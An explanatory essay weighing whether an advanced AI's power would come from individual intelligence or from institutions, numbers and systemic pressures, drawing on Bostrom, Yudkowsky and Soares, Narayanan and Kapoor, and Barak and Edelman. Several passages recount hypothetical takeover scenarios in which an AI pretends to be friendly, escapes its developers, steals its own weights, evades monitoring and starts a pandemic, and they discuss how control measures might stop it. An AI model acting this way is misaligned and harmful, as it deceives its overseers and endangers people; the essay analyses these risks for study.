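# Where an advanced AI's power would come from: individual intelligence or collective, institutional and systemic forces

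## Intelligence, power and who holds it

Researchers have argued for decades about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could gain enough power to harm or sideline humanity, and they disagree even more about where that power would come from. The oldest account attributes it to intellect. In a 1965 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so Good expected the machine to design better ones and human intelligence to fall far behind. Later writers have pointed to other sources of power, such as the people who own AI systems and the offices they hold, the number of copies a data centre can run, and economic pressures that nobody directs.

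Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined it as the ability to reach one's goals in many different domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition the most intelligent person who ever lived was Stalin.

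The obvious fix is to define intelligence more narrowly, for example as skill with abstract concepts. Stalin then ranks lower, but the definition no longer gives a reason to expect intelligence to bring power. Patel notes that "the physicists are not running the world" and suspects, without citing figures, that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height. Both definitions leave a problem whether or not he is right. If intelligence means getting what one wants, a superintelligent AI is powerful by definition, but that gives no reason to think that making models better at programming will produce one. If intelligence means reasoning well, people may well build a superintelligent AI, but whether it would be powerful is a question of fact.

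### Two meanings of intelligence

Patel's first answer has a respectable source in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where the computer scientists Legg and Hutter sought a measure of intelligence that would suit machines and animals as well as people. They kept what psychologists' definitions had in common, which was an individual that tries to succeed at something in its environment and has to learn because that environment is not fully predictable. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. This is goal-achieving intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it as a leading candidate, and notes that Legg and Hutter had examined more than 70 other definitions.

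Legg and Hutter's formal definition handles the case of Stalin better than Patel's wording does. It treats an agent as only a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. Everything else is part of the environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that the agent tries to accumulate. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are strongly biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. An army or a party apparatus would also count as part of the environment, so a proper comparison would put Stalin and everyone else through the same environments, in most of which nobody obeys him. His record as ruler of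 the Soviet Union is very little evidence of whether he would do well or badly.

A drawback of measuring intelligence across many environments is that a high score doesn't show how much an agent would achieve in the actual world, starting from its actual position. But worldly success alone is an odd measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

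Cognitive ability, the narrower notion, is skill at mental tasks such as reasoning, planning and prediction, measured apart from the resources or position of whoever has it. Legg and Hutter quote a similar statement signed by 52 experts, and comment that intelligence in their own sense is the *effect* of such capacities. Cognitive ability is one cause of getting what one wants, and money, allies and luck are others.

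A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already raised Patel's dilemma. Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent's optimization power by ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then working out what share are at least as good as the one it brought about. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits, because halving the field 20 times leaves roughly a millionth of it. The reader asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky had suggested an answer a few weeks earlier in *Optimization* (2008), which was to divide optimization power by the resources used. Natural selection then scores low on intelligence, because it needed aeons and a planet's worth of material to make the butterfly. The division is harder for Stalin, because someone would have to express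 the secret police, the party's loyalty and the country's coal in a single unit. It is cleaner to hold every other input fixed, raise cognitive ability alone, and see how much more gets done. Economists would recognise the result as a rate of return, in this case the returns to intelligence.

### Power to and power over

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the resistance of others. This definition combines two ideas that political theorists often keep apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes both. *Power over* is a relation between people. The sociologist Max Weber described it as the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance, and the political scientist Robert Dahl as getting someone to do what they would otherwise not do. *Power to* is a capacity, which Thomas Hobbes identified with a person's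 present means of obtaining some future good, and Hannah Arendt with the human ability to act in concert.

An AI system can have a lot of intelligence and little power over people, or the reverse. A program that designs a new antibiotic lets doctors do more but doesn't direct anyone. Software that allocates warehouse shifts has power over the staff, though its reasoning might be simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The staff turn up because they accept their employer's right to set the hours. This is authority, which is power that exists because people accept someone's right to direct them. Patel explains Trump's power in the same way.

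Power can also go unused. The political theorist Steven Lukes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a potentiality that may never become actual. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence that an AI system lacks power, since the system may just have had no opportunity or motive to use it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power as a means to it, and finds that few versions of the argument discuss at any length what power is. In one leading theorem in the field, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could seek this "power to" out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. Anyone who concludes from this argument that AI would disempower humanity needs to add a claim about "power over" people and argue for it separately.

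### How an argument slides

An argument can begin with one meaning of intelligence and end with another. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) critiques a well-known example. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human survival.

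Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means the general human sort, only more of it, in the premise about control, but skill at finding means to a given end in the premise about goals. If the premises use the word in different senses, no conclusion follows from combining them. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess computer that seized the world's electricity supply to improve its play would be looking beyond the game, as the general would. They ask why a system capable of that should be incapable of reflecting on whether winning at chess matters so much.

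Müller and Cannon conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, but their example doesn't support that conclusion. A general who can reconsider the war may still choose to fight it. They accept that an AI might have moral insight and no motivation to act on it, though they think anyone who relies on this possibility must defend it. Their diagnosis of the slide is more convincing than their conclusion, and it applies equally to arguments from intelligence to power.

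*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, attributes one such chain to four speakers: AI reaches and passes human-level intelligence; a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones; therefore humans cannot control it. In the first step, "intelligence" most naturally means cognitive ability, which tests measure. In the second, it also includes the ability to get one's way with people. Cognitive ability may bring this other ability, but that is the claim in dispute, and a listener may not notice it because the argument uses the same word throughout.

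The word "superintelligence" invites the same slip. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in a 2014 book as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition covers thinking, not money or armies, so the link to power needs an argument. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity had given humans spectacular power over their surroundings. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) replied in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A supercomputer might compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, he suggested, but it might instead compare as an elephant does to a mouse. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis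 had overstated Bostrom's position, since Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could produce omnipotence. The correction is fair, but it does not answer Davis's objection, because one can doubt that power grows in step with intelligence without assuming that anyone believes in omnipotence.

A system can also have more power than its abilities alone would suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats benchmark scores as evidence about capabilities, not as direct measures of danger. It says a system can have grave consequences without being better than people at everything, if it has specialised abilities, is widely deployed and influences important decisions.

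### Models, instances and agents

Talk of "an AI" gaining power also leaves open what counts as one AI. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which engineers produce by training on huge amounts of text and other data. The file does nothing until a company loads it onto chips and feeds in some text. The chips then compute a reply, and the running copy is called an instance. Many instances of the same model can run at once, so one might be correcting a student's essay while another reviews a contract. They have the same weights, and therefore the same underlying abilities and flaws, but each works from its own text, called its context. Instances share no memory of their work unless someone gives them a way to share it, such as a common folder.

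In current industry usage, an agent is a model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop. Suppose a shop owner asks for a cheaper supplier of paper bags. The model writes a first step, such as a web search. The program runs the search and adds the results to the context, then the model writes another step, and so on until the job is done or a limit stops it. A step can also be to start more instances of the model and give each a piece of the work. An agent with an email account and a company credit card can order the bags itself, whereas a chatbot affects the world through the people who read its replies.

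Copying an AI model has no close human counterpart. A firm that wants another excellent engineer has to find someone whom others have spent twenty-odd years raising and educating. A firm with one excellent model can run a thousand instances of it as soon as it pays for the chips and electricity, so computing power becomes the bottleneck. A reader who commented on Patel's post thought he had underrated copying, because thousands of near-identical copies might pursue collective goals in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even detect. However, identical weights do not guarantee shared goals. Two instances of one model may be working for rival companies on opposite instructions, and researchers have to test whether copies would cooperate against their operators.

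### Where power comes from and who has it

People in this debate often conflate where power comes from with who or what holds it. The source may be cognition, resources, authority or numbers. The unit of analysis, meaning whatever is said to hold the power, may be a single AI instance, a group of AIs, an organisation or a whole social system.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches a scenario in which one AI improves itself, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. The power in this scenario comes from cognition and belongs to a single system, although Yudkowsky deliberately writes of "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. The question of whether to credit ability to an individual or to something larger had come up in 2008, when a reader pointed out to him that the same person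 could build a motor vehicle with a workshop and a junkyard but only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew.

Patel also gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Cognition was a source of power for Britain, but Trevithick had plenty of it and gained little power himself.

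| Source of power | Unit that holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | One instance | An AI works out how to build molecular factories and orders the parts by email |
| Numbers | A group of AIs | Thousands of copies of one model divide a single plan among themselves |
| Resources | An organisation | A company owns the data centres that its competitors have to rent |
| Authority | An organisation | A tax office sends out demands, and people pay because they accept its right to tax them |
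| Cognition | A whole social system | Britain's inventors make the country powerful while one of the best of them dies poor |

Other pairings are possible, and an argument about one row may not apply to the next. A proof that no single AI instance could outwit a government would not cover ten thousand instances, or a government that uses them on its own citizens.

Power is hardest to picture when it belongs to a whole system, because nobody may be in control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some theorists see power less as a property of particular actors than as something social systems distribute, enabling some people to act and not others. The corresponding idea in the AI debate is a systemic force, a pressure that arises from many actors' interactions and that none of them directs. If each firm automates because its competitors do, workers can lose their influence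 without anyone planning it.

Each of four positions on where an advanced AI's power would come from also implies who would hold it. On the individual view, a single AI system could use reasoning far better than any human's to gain resources and eventually control. On the institutional view, power depends on tools and authority, so it belongs to the people and organisations that control them, and an AI would have it only if people gave it such a position. On the collective view, many AI instances, working together or running entire firms, could outcompete humanity without a mastermind among them. On the systemic view, competition and other undirected pressures could shift decisions from people to machines until humans had little influence left, even if no person or AI intended this.

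## The case that a superior mind would gain power

People who expect an AI system to gain power through sheer intellect believe that the returns to intelligence stay large above the human level, so a mind far better than ours would have many more ways to steer the world. They also believe that people can, in practice, build such a mind. Someone can hold either belief without the other. For example, a person who thinks AI will soon surpass every human scientist may still expect the extra ability to achieve little, because drug trials take years and governments have armies.

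In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains", not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He added that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a machine with much more of it would speed up that development. His 2014 book of the same title works out how that might happen, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the argument its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

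### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, just as algebra is beyond dogs.

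Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), from an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's later book, gives an everyday example. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain, an employee may try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other individual would. Any cleverness the company contributes went into its procedures months or years earlier.

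The three forms suit different jobs. A person who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom calls this a difference in "direct reach". He thinks the forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. That holds only if each is good enough at AI research, and it leaves open how long the work would take.

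Bostrom is confident that machines can go well beyond biological minds because of the materials they are made from. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he estimates that electronic components run about ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate about two million times as fast. A computer can also be larger than a skull, and engineers can edit or copy its software. However, these speeds are for individual components and do not guarantee fast thinking, since a modern language model performs billions of operations to produce each word.

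### What a hundredfold speed-up would buy

Suppose an AI reasons exactly as well as a good human scientist, but 100 times as fast. In one week, it can do nearly two years of thinking. If a colleague sleeps for eight hours before answering a question, the AI has more than a month to think about something else. If it needs the result of a six-month clinical trial, it has to wait the equivalent of fifty years.

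The gain from faster thinking depends on how much of a job consists of thinking. If a human team needs a year to design a drug and six months to test it, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the year to under four days but still needs the six months. The whole project runs about three times as fast.

Bostrom's examples are more extreme. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fast mind would watch it fall for "several hours" and have time to order a replacement. That estimate is somewhat too long, since a cup dropped from a metre up lands in just under half a second, which the fast mind would experience as about an hour and a quarter. At a million times human speed, the copy would do roughly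 a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers have to wait for physical events. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their book's online supplement, they reply that better thinking partly replaces experiments. A good enough reasoner may find the answer in earlier observations or devise a quicker test that is just as reliable. They point to AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. In the drug example, the AI might find an early sign in the blood that predicts which patients will recover, but it could not make them recover sooner. Someone would still have to establish that the sign was reliable.

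*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary AI company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies but the same total computing power. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a large and very fast automated workforce to make much more. This is a reasonable challenge to the view that extra thinking adds nothing. But the two cases may not be symmetrical, because a company short of researchers wastes computing power, while one with unlimited researchers may be limited by it.

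### From superpowers to world domination

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world.

| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
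| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that beats any individual human security expert doesn't have the hacking superpower if all the experts together, using their own AI tools, can still keep it out. Under this definition, it is hardly surprising that a system with several superpowers would win. It is harder to show that any system would acquire them while everyone else's tools were improving too. Bostrom answers that one superpower could lead to others, since an AI that excelled at AI research could build itself better social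 skills.

His takeover scenario begins with researchers building a "seed AI" that gradually becomes more helpful in improving itself. Once it contributes more to its own improvement than they do, an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then secretly works out a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from its developers. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

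By the end of its preparations, the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. According to Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, he defines this as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder could use them to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

Whether one project gets that far ahead depends largely on how fast the intelligence explosion is. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart. If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten years, the second laboratory is never far behind, but if it takes one month, the first has superintelligence five months before the second reaches human-level AI.

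The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's notes, doubted that a small group could do this. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are most useful to their inventors when many people pay to use them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equivalent to $10 trillion of ordinary effort, which he noted was still a modest fraction of world output. The required jump shrinks as budgets grow, and the leading AI companies now spend many times what Christiano assumed. A project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same $10 trillion.

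A reader replied that an AI would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that had grown too dominant. But he accepted that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, so his disagreement with Bostrom is largely about how likely such a jump is.

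Grace raises the separate problem that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners might be using them for different purposes. She notes that this is what usually happens with new technologies. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, also predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, but it describes a contest between the free world and authoritarian states, chiefly China.

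Spain's conquests in the Americas are a favourite precedent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) recounts how Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and took apart the command structure of an empire of millions. It presents this as an example of what a small, cognitively superior system could do. But disease had weakened the Incas, they were fighting a civil war, and local allies added to the Spanish forces. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader of Grace's notes, answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking its advice. The conquest shows that a small force can exploit a divided society, but it is poor evidence that intelligence made the difference, because nobody has shown that Pizarro was more intelligent than Atahualpa.

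### Turning thought into resources

A newly trained AI owns nothing, so anyone arguing that it would gain power has to explain how it would turn good ideas into money, equipment and human help. Earning money is the easiest step to explain, because an AI can sell programming, designs or advice over the internet. Truth Terminal, an AI with its own social media account, had a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth about $51 million in 2025, though this came more from its fans' enthusiasm than from any skill in finance.

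Money is useful only while other people honour it, and large fortunes are more exposed to the risk that they will stop. When participants in *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI trader that gathered trillions of dollars, one predicted that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader dominate them.

Invention could bring in money or provide a direct advantage, such as a new weapon. It usually requires laboratories and factories as well as ideas, and the AI would have to rent or buy those facilities or persuade someone to lend them. Persuasion could therefore matter early on. An AI could hold thousands of conversations at once and remember what worked in each. One of Grace's readers doubted that anyone could learn influence quickly, and found that 155 government leaders from five countries had first taken office at an average age of 54. But that average also reflects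 seniority and election timing, and none of those leaders could practise on thousands of people at a time.

The remaining route is to find security flaws, which are mistakes in programs that let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading private files or running software on the owner's machines. An AI that found flaws faster than defenders could fix them might obtain computing power without paying for it and use it to run more copies of itself.

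Security specialists use the term "privilege escalation" when someone with few permissions on a system exploits a flaw to get more, as when a guest user gains the powers of an administrator. The real administrator was given those powers along with the password, and most power among people is also granted. A billionaire can move a fortune by signing a form because the bank recognises the signature. An heir inherits a house because he is legally entitled to it, and a far cleverer stranger has no claim to it. But intelligence can help someone gain power that they haven't been granted, by finding flaws to exploit.

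Power usually grows out of power that someone already has, as when money earns interest or an office attracts allies. On the individual view, an AI with few permissions could instead gain very great power in a short time. It is hard to name a person who has done this by intellect alone since societies developed property and government. A defender can fairly reply that nobody has ever been vastly smarter than everyone else, so the claim has never been tested, but that also leaves the view with little historical support. The case is probably strongest for software, where people wrote both the security measures and the flaws, and weakest where a human official has to recognise the person asking.

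### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They define superintelligence as a system that surpasses every human at almost every mental task and is smarter than humanity collectively. They also argue that such a system would end up with goals nobody intended, which is a separate dispute. Their case that it would then defeat humanity rests on three premises: intelligence gave humans their dominance, machine intelligence can go far beyond the human level, and a much smarter mind finds options that its opponents cannot foresee.

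**Intelligence gave humans their dominance.** Humans control the planet in a way that chimpanzees do not, and the difference has something to do with their brains. Many researchers, however, give most of the credit to accumulated culture. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* describes an emerging consensus that human achievements come from the ability to learn from other people and build on what they knew. On this account, large brains are more a result of culture than its cause. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, the economist Brad DeLong summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people are not all that much smarter than other apes but mature slowly, so their brains stay plastic for longer and can absorb far more from others. *What Makes Humans Smart?* (Shaw, 2023) reports that Henrich treats even language as part of this process, not as a separate invention that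 made it possible.

The timing of human progress favours the cultural account. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that changes in human intelligence cannot explain the enormous growth in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years. People with much the same brains as their ancestors developed farming, writing and industry. Another commenter objected that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. But those people had fire, clothing and stone tools, which each generation also taught the next to make and use.

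Individual brains still matter, because other apes also learn from one another, so social learning alone can't explain human dominance. A researcher who studied orangutans in Sumatra argued in Scientific American that intelligent animals are mostly the cultural ones. Yet orangutans have not accumulated knowledge as humans have. Something about the human brain made this possible, perhaps general reasoning or a narrower ability to copy and communicate. The premise is therefore half right. Individual ability was necessary for human dominance, but most of the growth in human power came later, without comparable growth in individual ability.

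This matters less for AI than one might think, because AI models learn from the text that human culture has produced. Bostrom observed in 2009 that each new copy of a machine mind could start with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas every child has to start from scratch. An advanced AI could have both the reasoning and the culture. But early humans competed with animals that had no comparable store of knowledge, while an AI would face eight billion people who could use that culture too.

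**Machine intelligence can go far beyond the human level.** No known law of physics makes the human brain the best possible thinker. It evolved to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and even within those limits people differ widely in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to get well past the human level by having AI systems automate AI research. How far that process goes depends on what Yudkowsky has called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when it works on improving minds. If each round of work makes a system 10 per cent more capable, it is more than 100 times as capable after 50 rounds. But if the first round yields 10 per cent and each later round yields half as much as the one before, the system never gets more than about 22 per cent above its starting level.

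Machines already far surpass humans at some narrow tasks. One of Grace's readers cited a chess match in which the program Stockfish beat a grandmaster by 3.5 points to 0.5, even though he had help from an older program. Yudkowsky and Soares have much broader abilities in mind. In their book, a fictional AI named Sable takes over the world. According to Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time it finishes training. Such a proof would show great mathematical ability, but it would be much weaker evidence that the AI could outmanoeuvre a government.

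**A much smarter mind finds options that its opponents cannot foresee.** Someone playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a war with a superintelligence, and they dismiss demands for an exact account of how it would win. Kraus reports that they compare humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The cavalry could not have prepared for aircraft because they did not know aircraft were possible.

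Both comparisons leave out resources. Chess players begin with the same pieces, and even the most skilled player cannot win with a lone king. The modern army has weapons that millions of people spent two centuries developing, and the factories that make them, but it is not necessarily cleverer than the cavalry. For the army comparison to work, a superintelligence would have to do much of that development itself, quickly, and then get the results built. Kraus grants that simulations and better use of existing data could greatly speed up its research, but doubts that this would make it easy to invent something like the microscopic self-replicating factories that Sable eventually builds.

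In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights and gets access to biological laboratories, where it starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks people could stop it at each of these steps. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check everything a more capable system writes for signs of a plot. But at many points in the story, Sable tries several tactics, and only one needs to work.

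The disagreement is partly about whether a takeover would need every step in a sequence to succeed or just one of several alternative routes. A plan with five steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of success works about a third of the time. If there are instead five routes that each have a 20 per cent chance, at least one works about two thirds of the time. Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. In practice, one failed attempt could expose the AI and ruin the rest, so the AI has a strong reason to wait and people have a strong reason to look for small failures.

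Other AI systems might also resist. Kraus suggests that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, many of them working for people who don't want any single system to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave people out. They may be right, but in that case humans would lose to a coalition rather than to a single mind. Even Sable depends on many instances of itself working together.

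## The case that power lies in tools and in those who control them

If an advanced AI tried to take control, its opponents would have AI too, along with everything else people have built, from satellites to courts. On the institutional view, these resources matter more than how clever the AI is. People got most of their power from tools and organisations, and they can decide which of these an AI may use.

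The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor brought this view to a wide audience in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society, but over decades and without taking decisions away from people.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure the intelligence of different species on a single scale, though accounts of superintelligence often place mice, chimpanzees and people along one, with AI far beyond them. They also think power, "the ability to modify one's environment", matters rather than intelligence, and that people gained power through technology while their brains stayed much the same.

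Barak and Edelman made a similar argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They credit the scientific revolution with a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure in space. In their view, Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 rebuttal, the blogger oliviahelens asks where the technology came from if not from intelligence. The question is fair, but inventing a tool does not give the inventor control of it. For example, an engineer who designs a better excavator gives more power to whoever owns the excavators.

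Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which also depends on what the system has access to. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. Suppose a hospital uses one copy of a model to answer nurses' questions about drugs and another to order drugs. The copies are equally capable, but only the one that places orders can spend the hospital's money.

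People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into stopping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

### How people could keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society. On this account, AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into four stages. Researchers produce a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and eventually organisations and habits adapt. At each stage someone has to act, and can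 refuse or set conditions.

Many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. The guide cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. A better model would not by itself have the right to replace that equipment. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a self-improving AI to become the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes.

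They also think people can control an AI in many ways short of sealing it off from the world or having a person approve everything it does. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert someone when the system behaves unexpectedly. Operators can follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job requires. To counter misuse such as phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords, they would rely on mail filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would not try to build a model that refuses to write such emails, since a phishing email can look much like an ordinary one.

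According to the guide, controlling an AI without first aligning it, or giving it the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. He points out that the industrial revolution redefined work almost as completely.

This argument depends on people giving AI systems access slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove reliable in unimportant jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. They also expect companies to avoid poorly controlled AI because its mistakes would cost too much.

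### A planner against people with tools

Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion, arguing that people in a real-world struggle with an AI would use every tool they had, including AI. A ten-dollar calculator does arithmetic better than anyone alive, and nobody fears that calculators will take over. Chess programs are more worrying, because a human partner adds nothing to them, even their makers do not fully understand them, and they will sacrifice a queen to win much later. But the human in a chess match has to play without the help of such tools.

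Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. A short-term goal leads to a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Choosing shares to maximise next week's return is also a short-term goal, but maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its behaviour.

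Humanity would lose control only if somebody built a powerful AI with harmful long-term goals. Barak and Edelman accept that this could happen but do not think it would be enough. The AI would also have to defeat people equipped with powerful short-term AI. That would require long-term AI to be far more useful than short-term AI in several key areas, so that any country or company without it fell badly behind.

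They give several reasons to doubt this. Extra reasoning helps less as plans reach further into an unpredictable future, and they add that Swedish chief executives score lower on ability tests than Swedish doctors. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took generations of physicists to discover, yet undergraduates learn it, so a very capable AI might be able to justify its conclusions to people or to a simpler program. Engineers might also be able to extract the useful parts of an AI built to pursue long-term goals, without the goals themselves.

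The remaining reasons concern training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Suppose the reward comes only at the end, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of making the attempt fail. About 60 per cent of attempts at a ten-step task will succeed, but fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at a hundred-step task will, so the system has very few successes to learn from on the longer task. Barak and Edelman expected developers to rely on short-term training instead, and argued that such training would not usually produce long-term goals.

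One example is GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human text. To be right as often as possible over a long passage, GPT-3 could have written "blah" again and again. The first few would have been bad predictions, but after ten of them the next "blah" would have been easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

### The AI advisor and the AI CEO

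Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways an AI could help run a company. In the first, an AI advisor simulates the effects of possible decisions and suggests one, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains that this should increase the company's market share. The managers decide whether to try it. If market share hasn't grown after some months, they can stop, so they only have to trust the AI until they see the result.

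An AI CEO chooses a whole strategy, and its individual steps may bring no visible improvement and have no short explanation. A chess program might sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 729 million sequences of six moves, too many for anyone to read. The benefit also comes only at the end, so a company that abandoned the strategy halfway would have made its sacrifices for nothing. The board of directors would therefore have to follow the AI blindly.

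Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work outside games, because too many unforeseen events would upset them. They also doubt that sensible boards would hand over control to an AI, since boards often can't agree on whether a human chief executive is any good. They would expect an all-AI firm to have little or no advantage over a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

They consider an AI CEO that makes good decisions by superb intuition and can't explain them, but they found no evidence for one in the AI of 2022. However, a board wouldn't need an explanation if the AI had a long enough record of success, just as investors back a fund manager whose methods they don't understand.

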